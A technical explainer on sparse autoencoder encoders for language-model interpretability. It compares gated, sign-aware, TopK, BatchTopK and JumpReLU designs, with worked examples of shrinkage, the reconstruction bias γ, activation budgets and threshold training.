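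The auxiliary term requires a second pass through the decoder, which increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. To keep the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their baselines, ordinary L1-trained SAEs, 50% more latents than the gated SAEs.

### The reconstruction bias γ

Instead of comparing the lengths of outputs and inputs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ask which single factor would most improve the reconstructions. They define the reconstruction bias as

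$$\gamma=\arg\min_{\gamma'}\;E\big[\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}/\gamma'-\mathbf{x}\|_2^2\big],$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs. To solve this, write $s=1/\gamma'$ and expand the square:

$$s^2E\big[\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2\big]-2s\,E[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]+E\big[\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s=E[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]/E[\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2]$, and therefore

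$$\gamma=\frac{E\big[\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2\big]}{E[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}.$$

If γ is 0.8, the best uniform correction divides every reconstruction by 0.8, making it 25% longer. If γ is 1, no uniform correction helps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had the formula wrong in an earlier version and corrected it after Sam Marks pointed out the error. The two formulas agree when γ is 1, so the error did not affect the main result.

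The formula also shows why an unbiased reconstruction must be too short unless it is perfect. When γ is 1, $E[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]$ equals $E[\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2]$, and expanding the squared error gives

$$E\big[\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2\big]=E\big[\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2\big]+E\big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2\big].$$

This is Pythagoras' theorem with averages. Any remaining error makes the reconstruction shorter than the input, even without shrinkage.

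Suppose two perpendicular features have intensities 2 and 1, so that $\mathbf{x}=(2,1)$. An SAE that measures the stronger feature exactly and misses the weaker one gives $\hat{\mathbf{x}}=(2,0)$. The ratio of their lengths is 0.89, but γ is $4/4=1$, because lengthening the reconstruction would make the correct magnitude too large without recovering the missing feature. If shrinkage also lowers the stronger feature's magnitude to 1.5, γ falls to $2.25/3=0.75$.

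Wright and Sharkey found length ratios of up to 0.89 in the first five layers of Pythia-70m. An unbiased SAE whose squared error was 20% of the squared length of its inputs would also give a ratio of about 0.89. Their ratios rose when they retrained without a penalty, so shrinkage was part of the cause, but you can't tell from the ratios alone how much of the shortfall it caused.

### Results on Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B

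The table compares SAEs with similar L0 on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. Loss recovered is 0% when zeros replace the activations and 100% when the reconstruction is perfect. The last column shows how much the model's next-token loss increases when the reconstructions replace the activations.

| SAE | Latents | L0 | γ | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 196,608 | 10.4 | 0.773 | 91.9% | 1.39 |
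| Gated | 131,072 | 10.0 | 1.003 | 96.7% | 0.56 |
| Baseline | 196,608 | 27.8 | 0.879 | 97.2% | 0.49 |
| Gated | 131,072 | 28.0 | 0.997 | 98.5% | 0.25 |

At an L0 of about 10, the baseline's reconstructions would need to be 29% longer to minimise their error, while the gated SAE's need almost no correction. The baseline with an L0 of 27.8 has a weaker sparsity penalty and shrinks its reconstructions less. Another gated SAE, not in the table, recovered as much loss as that baseline with an L0 of 12.3.

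Shrinkage depended on the SAE's location in the model. For Pythia-2.8B, the baselines' γ ranged from 0.55 to 1.02, with the lowest values on attention outputs and only mild shrinkage on the residual stream. Every gated SAE listed for that model had a γ between 0.985 and 1.012.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues checked whether gated latents were harder to interpret, as Anthropic's tanh latents had been. They had people rate 342 latents from the two kinds of SAE, without knowing which kind each came from, on a scale from 0 for uninterpretable to 2 for interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 0.26. This result is too weak to show that gated latents are more interpretable, but it makes it unlikely that they are much less so.

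### Correcting the magnitudes alone

A gated SAE might do better than a baseline SAE simply because its magnitudes are right. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on GELU-1L by freezing a baseline SAE's encoder and decoder and learning a scale and a shift for each latent's magnitude.

The correction removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE, so better magnitudes can't explain most of the improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the gated SAE also learns better encoder and decoder directions than an SAE with ordinary L1 training.

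The optimality condition from the previous section suggests how an L1 penalty could distort the decoder directions. Under the penalty, the reconstruction error still points partly along every active latent's direction. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions are usually active together. Each activation is too small by $\lambda/2$, and the decoder can reduce the error by tilting each direction towards the other, so that each latent makes up part of the other's shortfall. The directions then no longer match the features.

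There are two reasons to be careful about this conclusion. The rescaled baseline kept its original set of active latents, so some of the remaining gap could come from the gated SAE activating more suitable latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs tend to have many barely active latents, which raise L0 while contributing little to the reconstruction, and that pruning them might be an easy way to close part of the gap. The evidence on the decoder is also mixed. When a search algorithm replaced both encoders, the best baseline decoder did about as well as the best gated one, although the baseline decoder came from a much less sparse SAE.

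### What a γ of 1 leaves open

Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that gated SAEs solve shrinkage. By their measure this is right for typical settings, but the measure is a single number for a whole SAE. Take two perpendicular features that are equally common and equally intense. If one latent outputs 0.6 times its feature's intensity and the other 1.2 times, then

$$\gamma=\frac{0.6^2+1.2^2}{0.6+1.2}=1.$$

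One magnitude is 40% too low and the other is 20% too high, and γ is perfect.

Errors can also cancel within one latent. The rescaled latent from the previous section, which output 5.05 and 0.55 for intensities of 5 and 1, has a γ of exactly 1 because it already has the best single scale. γ also fails to detect regression dilution, because the diluted magnitudes already minimise the squared error.

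We should expect a gated SAE to have a γ near 1. No penalty acts on the magnitude path, so training can scale all the magnitudes up or down until rescaling no longer reduces the error, which is what a γ of 1 means. Such a value confirms that the penalty no longer biases the overall scale, but we can learn little from it about any particular latent.

In the Gemma-7B results, γ was not a reliable guide to how well an SAE preserved the model's predictions. One baseline at layer 27 had a nearly ideal γ of 1.022 but recovered only 47% of the loss, with fewer than 2% of its latents alive. At layer 6, a gated SAE with an L0 of 284.5 recovered 99.6% of the loss even though its γ was 2.56, meaning its reconstructions were far too long overall. This may be because γ weights inputs by their squared length, which lets a few very long activation vectors dominate it.

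The gate has a separate problem because it still trains under L1. For a feature that appears alone, the sparsity and auxiliary terms reduce to the single-latent loss from the previous section, with the gate's pre-activation in place of the output. The gate therefore opens only if the intensity is above $\lambda/2$, the same threshold as an ordinary L1-trained latent. At the same $\lambda$, the gated SAE recovers the magnitudes of strong instances correctly but misses the same faint ones that an ordinary SAE misses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty still acts on the threshold. γ can be 1 even when a feature is missing altogether, as the example with intensities of 2 and 1 showed.

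A latent that jumps to full size when its gate opens never outputs small non-zero values. Wieciech and colleagues measured the jump in their variant at six sites, three in each of two language models. The median latent's smallest non-zero output was between 19% and 66% of its typical non-zero magnitude, depending on the site. So a gated latent can't represent a feature fading gradually to zero, even if the feature fades that way in the model.

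### Signed magnitudes for opposed features

Gated latents are non-negative, so representing two opposed features takes two latents, as it does in Bal's toy SAE. In May 2026, Wieciech and colleagues introduced a gated SAE in which one latent can represent both.

Each latent projects the input onto its own decoder direction to get a reading $t$, which may be negative. The gate's pre-activation $\pi$ is a scaled and shifted copy of $t$. In the simplified form that they recommend, with one threshold $\theta$ and one gain $\rho$ for both signs, the output is

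$$a=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}(\rho t+b)&\text{if }\pi>\theta\\-\mathrm{ReLU}(-\rho t+b)&\text{if }\pi<-\theta\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As in the original gated SAE, the penalty acts on the gate and not on the magnitude.

Wieciech and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with known intensities, which let them check individual latents, as the 2024 γ can't. The data had 128 random axes in 512 dimensions. Each axis was active on 5% of inputs and positive in 70% of those cases, and positive and negative intensities followed different distributions. For each axis, they calculated the factor that would best correct the SAE's estimates, separately for positive and negative intensities. They also call this factor γ, but unlike the 2024 γ, it multiplies the estimate, so a value above 1 means that the estimate is too low.

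| SAE | Latents | Correction, positive side | Correction, negative side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 128 | 0.588 | −0.051 |
| Gated | 256 | 1.017 | 1.037 |
| Signed, with soft threshold | 128 | 1.243 | 1.256 |
| Sign-aware gated | 128 | 1.039 | 1.055 |

With one latent per axis, the ordinary gated SAE's estimates on the negative side were useless, and doubling the number of latents fixed this. The sign-aware SAE did about as well with half as many latents. The signed SAE with a soft threshold, trained with an ordinary L1 penalty, gave estimates about 20% too low on both sides, so allowing negative outputs doesn't prevent shrinkage by itself. The gate removes most of the shrinkage, though a small underestimate remains.

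Here too, errors on individual axes partly cancel in the average. The gated SAE with 256 latents had an average positive correction only 0.017 away from 1, but individual axes were 0.050 away on average, some too high and others too low.

This result also depends on having little interference. In a toy model with 16 opposed pairs packed into two dimensions, the sign-aware SAE could represent a pair with one latent as long as only one pair was active at a time. With two or more active, fewer than 5% of pairs had a single latent that pointed along their axis and gave the right sign, although the outputs still correlated at about 0.55 with the true intensities. The toy model is far more crowded than a real model's activations, so it is closer to a stress test than a prediction of how the SAE would perform on a real model.

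On activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, the median correction for individual latents was between about 2 and 3 instead of 1. The medians for the positive and negative sides were within 0.05 of each other. Wieciech and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the learned thresholds select inputs, not to L1 shrinkage. AbsTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents with the largest absolute pre-activations, had a median of about 1.00, but they say this follows from its lack of a learned threshold and doesn't show better calibration. Nobody knows the true intensities in a real model, so these results are weaker evidence about magnitudes than the synthetic test. They still suggest that removing the L1 penalty from the magnitude path may not give every latent the right scale.

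When a latent's magnitude is signed, a change from 3 to −3 usually means a switch from one property to another rather than movement along one scale, such as from pressure that is too high to pressure that is too low. Wieciech and colleagues showed two language models examples from both sides of 150 latents without revealing where the examples came from. The models agreed on a verdict for 135 latents and found a coherent opposition in only two. They judged the sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for sides paired at random.

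The two signs nevertheless had opposite effects on the model's predictions. Wieciech and colleagues set latents to a range of positive and negative values and compared the resulting changes in next-token probabilities. On a score where 1 means the extremes have exactly opposite effects, the sign-aware latents averaged 0.83, and the effects generally changed steadily with the latent's value. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing the activations either way along them disrupted the predictions similarly. Pairs of almost opposite latents from the ordinary gated SAE scored between −0.38 and −0.71. AbsTopK's signed latents scored about as well as the sign-aware ones, so the opposite effects probably come from allowing negative outputs rather than from the gate.

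## TopK and BatchTopK encoders under a fixed activation budget, from June 2024

A gated SAE keeps the L1 penalty but stops it from acting on the magnitudes. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty and limited the number of active latents directly, an idea they took from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. They trained SAEs on GPT-2-small and GPT-4, and the largest SAE had 16 million latents.

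### Keeping the k largest pre-activations

The encoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* computes every latent's pre-activation, keeps the $k$ largest, and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

The number $k$ is the activation budget. Every input gets $k$ active latents, so researchers can choose L0 instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. The main loss is the squared error alone:

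$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

Gao and colleagues add a small loss term to revive dead latents. It trains those latents to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave, so it doesn't affect the active latents' magnitudes.

The single-latent calculation from the section on L1 shows why shrinkage disappears. With one feature of intensity $g$, the loss is $(a-g)^2$, which is lowest at $a=g$ instead of $g-\lambda/2$. With several active latents, the best magnitudes satisfy

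$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})=0$$

for each of them, where the L1 penalty would leave $\lambda/2$ on the right. Lowering a magnitude from this point only increases the error. Training also no longer needs a fixed length for the decoder directions, but Gao and colleagues still hold them at length one because it slightly improves reconstruction.

*AbsTopK* (2025) derives the ReLU from an L1 penalty and TopK from an L0 penalty. TopK is therefore a form of hard thresholding.

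Zeroing the small readings also reduces regression dilution. In the earlier example, interference halved the magnitude of a feature present on 1% of inputs. If TopK activates the latent only when the feature is present, the best scale rises from 0.5 to $4/4.04$, or 0.99.

TopK selection wouldn't prevent shrinkage if another penalty acted on the outputs. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a TopK variant whose loss, in its simplest form, adds half the sum of the squared outputs. For one latent with output $a$ and true intensity $g$, $(a-g)^2+a^2/2$ is lowest at $a=2g/3$, so a third of the intensity is lost. In their tests, this kind of penalty reduced the SAEs' explained variance from 90.0% to 84.6%.

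Gao and colleagues rescale every activation vector to the same length before encoding it, which also affects the magnitudes read from the OpenAI SAEs. If two vectors contain a feature at the same intensity but one vector is twice as long, the feature's magnitude comes out half as large in the longer one. This matters most at the start of a text. At most layers of GPT-2-small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others.

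### The refinement test

The encoder could still produce low magnitudes for some reason other than a penalty, so Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage directly. They ran the encoder on an input and recorded which latents were active. They then kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, and searched for the non-negative magnitudes that reconstructed the input with the smallest squared error. The search adjusted the magnitudes in small steps that reduced the error and reset any negative value to zero. If the encoder's magnitudes were too small, the search would increase them.

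In the earlier example of two features at 120°, an L1 penalty lowered the magnitudes from 2 and 1 to 1.8 and 0.8. Refinement raises them back to 2 and 1.

Refinement raised the magnitudes on average in SAEs trained with L1, while the changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and showed no bias in either direction. It improved the reconstructions of both kinds of SAE, as well as the language model's predictions when the reconstructions replaced its activations. But it closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK, so shrinkage explains only some of the difference, as in the comparison with gated SAEs.

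In July 2026, Bal repeated the test on the toy network described earlier. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise has a random intensity between 0 and 1. Bal made some features matter more than others in training, and the network represented the 22 most important and dropped the other 10. Bal then used 5,000 new inputs to compare a TopK SAE with $k=4$ to an L1-trained SAE with an average L0 of 4.23, both with 128 latents.

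Refinement closed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap and raised its active magnitudes by 22.5% on average. It closed 65% of the TopK SAE's gap but lowered the mean magnitude by only 0.05%. So TopK's magnitudes were not biased, but many could still be improved, and refinement raised some and lowered others by nearly equal amounts.

Even here, where Bal knows the planted intensities, the test compares the encoder's magnitudes with those that reconstruct best. These can differ from the true intensities if the support is wrong.

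Bal also tested whether latents respond to their features at all. For each of the 22 represented features, Bal found the latent with the closest decoder direction and presented 500 inputs containing only that feature. Bal then zeroed the latent, which should reduce the toy network's output for that feature and leave the other outputs unchanged. With $k=4$, the intended output fell by a median of 169 times the average change in the others. With $k=13$, the median was zero because 17 of the 22 latents were never active on their feature's inputs.

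Bal's abstract wrongly describes this 77% as a share of the features that passed the usual recovery test (a cosine of at least 0.90), since only 11% of the features passed it in that SAE. In a rerun with stricter control over randomness, 18 of the 22 passed at $k=13$, and three of those 18 had latents that never responded. At $k=4$ it was two of 22, one of them feature 8 from the earlier example. The jump from 11% to 18 of 22 between runs means none of these rates is a stable estimate.

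### What a budget of three does to magnitudes

Suppose an SAE has $k=3$. Latents A to E match five perpendicular features. Latents F and G match two more features, which have cosines of 0.1 and 0.05 with D's feature and are perpendicular to the other four. One input contains the features of A to E at intensities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Another contains only D's feature, also at intensity 2.

| Latent | Five features: pre-activation | Five features: output | One feature: pre-activation | One feature: output |
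|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| G | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The crowded input has more features than the budget allows, so D and E output zero although their features are present. This barely raises the loss, because A, B and C account for 91% of the vector's squared length. The other input has fewer features than the budget allows, so F and G activate on interference alone.

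D's feature has the same intensity on both inputs, but D outputs 0 on one and 2 on the other. Gao and colleagues point out that a TopK encoder without an encoder bias is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes from input to input. Here the threshold is between 2 and 3 on the crowded input and below 0.1 on the other. A changing threshold can put inputs in the wrong order. If D's feature had an intensity of 2.9 on the crowded input, it would still rank below C and D would output 0, while at an intensity of 0.5 on its own, D would output 0.5. By contrast, an L1 penalty gives a lone feature the same cutoff on every input.

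The refinement test would show no error on the crowded input, because it keeps the support fixed and the magnitudes of A, B and C are already exact. It can also miss a wrong magnitude. If C's and D's features had a cosine of 0.3, the encoder would give C a magnitude of 3.6 instead of 3 and would still drop D. With D fixed at zero, 3.6 is also the best magnitude for reconstruction, since C can then cover part of what D would have contributed.

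The same problems seem to occur in GPT-2-small. Gao and colleagues examined the latents that were active most often. One, active on about 40% of tokens, becomes more active as a text goes on, and another, active on about 35%, becomes less active. The budget was probably cutting off their lower values. A third latent responds to the first token of a text, usually with an output between 14.6 and 14.8. It is also active at much lower values on later tokens. Gao and colleagues couldn't interpret these weaker activations and suspect interference.

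Spurious activity is still less of a problem in TopK SAEs than in L1-trained SAEs. Gao and colleagues described each latent by the token patterns that activate it. At a similar L0, the share of activity these descriptions covered was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for L1-trained latents, though precision was slightly lower for TopK.

Raising $k$ after training doesn't reliably recover the missing features. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on CLIP, a model of images and text, TopK SAEs trained with $k=32$ or $k=64$ stopped improving soon after the budget passed its training value, while ReLU SAEs kept improving as more latents were included. Gao and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs overfit to their training $k$, and that training with several values of $k$ reduced this. The likely reason for the overfitting is that a pre-activation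 below the cutoff never contributes to the reconstruction during training, so training doesn't calibrate it as a magnitude.

Gao and colleagues themselves call a fixed number of latents per token "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to constrain the average.

### Sharing the budget across a batch

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) constrain the average number of active latents per input to $k$. During training, the encoder keeps the $nk$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so one input may use many latents and another only a few.

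If the two inputs in the table form a batch, the pooled budget is six. The six largest pre-activations are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the crowded input and 2 from the other. Every feature present gets its correct magnitude, and F and G stay at zero. The recovery is exact only because the batch contains six features, the same number as the budget. With two copies of the crowded input, the encoder would keep A, B and C twice and lose D and E again.

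Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2-small and Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ between 16 and 64. At the same $k$, BatchTopK SAEs generally reconstructed the activations better than TopK SAEs. The BatchTopK SAEs used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs with very few latents were start-of-text tokens, which carry little information.

Pooling makes a latent's output depend on whatever else is in the batch, which is no good for a measurement. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with one fixed threshold:

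$$\theta=E_{\mathbf{X}}\big[\min\{f_{ij}(\mathbf{X}) : f_{ij}(\mathbf{X})>0\}\big]$$

Here $f_{ij}(\mathbf{X})$ is the output of latent $j$ on input $i$ of the batch $\mathbf{X}$. They average the smallest positive output from each of many batches. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the reason for the switch is that an input's magnitudes should not depend on the other inputs in its batch.

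*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes out the rule for inference:

$$f_{ij}=\tilde f_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[\tilde f_{ij}>\theta]$$

A pre-activation $\tilde f_{ij}$ above the threshold passes through unchanged, as it did in training if it was selected. Switching to the threshold at inference therefore changes which latents are active but doesn't rescale any magnitudes. Suppose the smallest surviving output was 0.9 in one training batch, 1.0 in another and 1.1 in a third, giving a threshold of 1. A pre-activation of 0.95 would have been kept in the first batch but becomes zero at inference, and one of 1.05 would have been set to zero in the third but is now kept. Only the outputs for such borderline pre-activations change, and they change by the full size of the pre-activation.

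Such differences should be small with large batches. Bussmann and colleagues used 4,096 inputs at a time, so with $k=32$ each batch kept 131,072 readings, and the cutoff probably varied little. At inference, however, the average L0 is no longer fixed. If new texts produce stronger readings than the training data, more latents will pass the threshold.

The fixed threshold is clearly better than TopK for measuring intensity. D's reading of 2 now gives the same output on both inputs in the table, regardless of the other latents' readings, though interference can still change D's reading itself. All latents also share one threshold, so a latent with typically weak readings loses more of its range than one with strong readings. JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a separate threshold for each latent.

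*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) introduces another way for the batch to affect which latents stay active. Its encoder scores each latent over the whole batch, for example by the total size of its activations, and applies BatchTopK only to the pool of latents with the best scores. If the pool is small, it may exclude a latent that activates strongly on one input and not on the others, which sets that latent's magnitude on that input to zero. The method is the same as ordinary BatchTopK when the pool includes every latent.

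### When the budget is too small

An activation budget that is too small can also change what the latents measure. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if an SAE can activate fewer latents than there are features present, it learns directions that mix features that often occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. The first feature tends to appear with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. With L0 lowered to 1.8, training that started from this correct solution moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, that component was negative. When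 the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them.

They prove the general point with two perpendicular features and an SAE that can activate one latent per input. In their example, both features have an intensity of 1 when present. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear together on another 40%, and the remaining inputs are empty. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever they appear together, so the average squared error is 0.4. If we tilt this latent towards feature 2 by an angle $\varphi$ and keep the other latent on feature 2, the error becomes

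$$0.4\,\big[\sin^2\varphi+(1-\sin 2\varphi)\big].$$

This is lowest at about 32°, at 0.15. The encoder uses the same tilted direction, so the latent outputs 0.85 when feature 1 is alone and 1.38 when both features are present, even though feature 1 has an intensity of 1 in both cases.

These magnitudes aren't shrunk in the usual sense. Each is already optimal for its latent's direction, so refinement wouldn't change it, and the reconstruction bias γ is exactly 1. The latent is measuring a mixture of features. If the other latent's direction can also change, it can point halfway between the features, which lets the autoencoder reconstruct every input perfectly. The latent for feature 1 then outputs 1 when only feature 1 is active and 0 when feature 2 is also active.

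Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger toy model had 50 features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE they built from the true directions and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed L0 would therefore favour the first SAE over the one with the true directions, which weakens the case for TopK and BatchTopK that rests on such comparisons.

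Too large a budget also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas mixing affected every latent at an L0 of 5. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 during training still had many incorrect latents at the end. One whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no list of true features for real language models, so they measured mixing indirectly. Latents that contain parts of the same features should point in more similar directions, which can be measured by the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In the BatchTopK SAEs they trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, each with 32,768 latents, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best at classifying text from a few latents.

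Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 below 100 is very common among published SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues used budgets of 16 to 64 on Gemma 2 2B, so mixing may have affected their latents too. But the evidence from language models is less direct than the toy results. On one Gemma layer, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this measure mainly for ruling out budgets that are clearly wrong. The classification tests measure whether latents can detect a property, and a latent with distorted magnitudes may still do this well.

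There may be no single budget that suits every latent. On Gemma-2-2b, some latents seemed to mix features less at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed to mix them more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the shared threshold was too low for some latents and too high for others.

They regard this as a form of feature hedging, which Chanin and colleagues had described in SAEs with too few latents. A narrow SAE has no latent for some features, so it adds parts of them to latents for correlated features. Correcting the budget doesn't remove the mixing caused by having too few latents. In a version of the larger toy model with 25 latents for 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of around 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once, but some mixing remained.

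Another option is to compute a budget for each input. Lee and colleagues did this in 2025 with Approximate Feature Activation SAEs. They assumed that feature directions are as close to perpendicular as possible, so the squared length of an activation vector should roughly equal the sum of the squared intensities. The encoder adds latents until their combined size approaches the length of the input. In the table, the crowded input has a squared length of 55, which takes all five features to reach, while D alone accounts for the other input's squared length of 4.

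According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, these SAEs have a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical, and their loss contains an extra setting that may itself affect L0. The target length could partly explain the high L0. An imperfect but unbiased reconstruction is shorter than its input, so matching the full length requires making up the difference with latents that don't belong in the reconstruction.

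### Near-ties at the cutoff

A tiny change in the input can switch a latent near the cutoff between zero and its full value. Baker and Li measured the gap between the smallest latent value kept and the largest one dropped in a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and $k=256$, trained on the one-layer model GELU-1L. The median gap was 0.0001, with the activations divided by about 25.5.

In Bal's audit, one latent in the SAE with $k=13$ was so close to the cutoff that a difference in rounding between the Linux and Windows versions of the same software changed the count of unresponsive latents. The count for the SAE with $k=4$ was the same on both.

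Baker and Li mainly studied SAEs that add random noise to every pre-activation before selection, in the hope of learning more general latents. They passed the same token through a trained SAE twice, with fresh noise each time, and compared the two sets of active latents. At the lowest noise level, about 116 of the 256 latents appeared in both sets. At the highest, about 36 did, compared with 32 for two random sets. The noisy TopK SAEs also reconstructed their inputs less accurately, explaining between 25% and 75% of the variance, compared with 90% without noise.

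BatchTopK was less stable than TopK at all but the highest noise level, so pooling the budget doesn't help here. Ordinary SAEs don't have this noise, and even its lowest level was at least 80 times the typical gap at the cutoff, so these figures don't measure how often latents switch in normal use. A budget of 256 latents for 512 dimensions is also unusually large, which makes near-ties more likely. The nearly tied readings may be small, in which case a switch damages the support more than the reconstruction.

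Baker and Li ran the same test on JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent has its own learned threshold and doesn't compete with other latents to be active. At a similar L0, about 83% of the active latents stayed the same between passes. The reconstructions still got worse as the noise increased, even though the set of active latents remained about as stable, so noise in the magnitudes themselves may have caused some of the damage.

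## JumpReLU encoders and learned thresholds, from July 2024

After training, a BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all of its latents. The JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier, in July 2024, has a separate threshold for each latent and learns it during training. Its activation function is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases}z&\text{if }z>\theta\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

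where $z$ is the latent's pre-activation and $\theta$ is its threshold, a positive number. A reading above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a reading below it becomes zero.

A JumpReLU latent with $\theta=1$ and an L1-trained latent with $\lambda=2$ both output zero for intensities below 1, so both miss an instance of intensity 0.8. Above 1, the JumpReLU latent leaves the intensity unchanged, while the L1-trained latent subtracts 1, turning intensities of 3 and 1.2 into 2 and 0.2. The L1-trained latent therefore makes the stronger instance look ten times as intense as the weaker one, when it is only 2.5 times as intense.

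Konda and colleagues had already used the JumpReLU function in 2015, and Erichson and colleagues named it in 2019, in work on defending networks against adversarial attacks. Taggart's ProLU SAE (2024) also learned a threshold, with a different gradient estimate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of their comparisons because Gao and colleagues had already found that it reconstructed less well than gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

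A gated SAE with tied paths is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, as mentioned earlier. To find its threshold, write $z$ for the output of its magnitude path before the ReLU:

$$z=e^{r}\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{mag}}$$

The gate opens when $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})$ is above $-b_{\text{gate}}$, or equivalently when $z$ is above $b_{\text{mag}}-e^{r}b_{\text{gate}}$. If positive, this value is the JumpReLU threshold. The gated latent from the earlier example had a gate bias of −0.5 and no other adjustment, so its threshold is 0.5. To learn the threshold, a gated SAE needs an L1 penalty on the gate and an auxiliary reconstruction loss, while a JumpReLU SAE penalizes the number of active latents directly.

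### Training a threshold on a flat loss

The loss is the squared error plus a fixed cost for each active latent:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The second term is a sparsity penalty, $\lambda$ times L0. It gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights train on reconstruction alone, as they do in a TopK SAE.

The thresholds also have no gradient, at least on any finite set of inputs, for the same reason that the gate of a gated SAE has none. For example, if a latent's pre-activations on three inputs are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, raising its threshold from 1 to 1.1 changes none of the outputs.

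Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by considering the average loss over all possible inputs. Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on a small fraction of them, so the average changes smoothly. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial E[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\big(E[I_i\mid\pi_i=\theta_i]-\lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the latent's pre-activation and

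$$I_i=2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the pre-activation at the threshold, so it measures how many inputs a small change in the threshold would affect. The term $E[I_i\mid\pi_i=\theta_i]$ is the average increase in squared error on those inputs if the latent switched off. (This is exact only if the reconstruction includes the latent at half its value when the pre-activation equals the threshold.) Switching the latent off also removes a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$. If the added error is larger than $\lambda$, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold, and if it is smaller, training raises the threshold.

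To estimate this gradient from a batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use straight-through estimators, which leave the SAE's outputs unchanged but substitute an artificial derivative in the backward pass. When a latent's pre-activation falls within a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold, they set the derivative of the latent's output with respect to $\theta$ to $-\theta/\varepsilon$, and that of its contribution to L0 to $-1/\varepsilon$. Outside the window, both are zero. When a rising threshold passes a pre-activation, the output drops abruptly by $\theta$ and L0 by 1. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ spreads these drops over the window.

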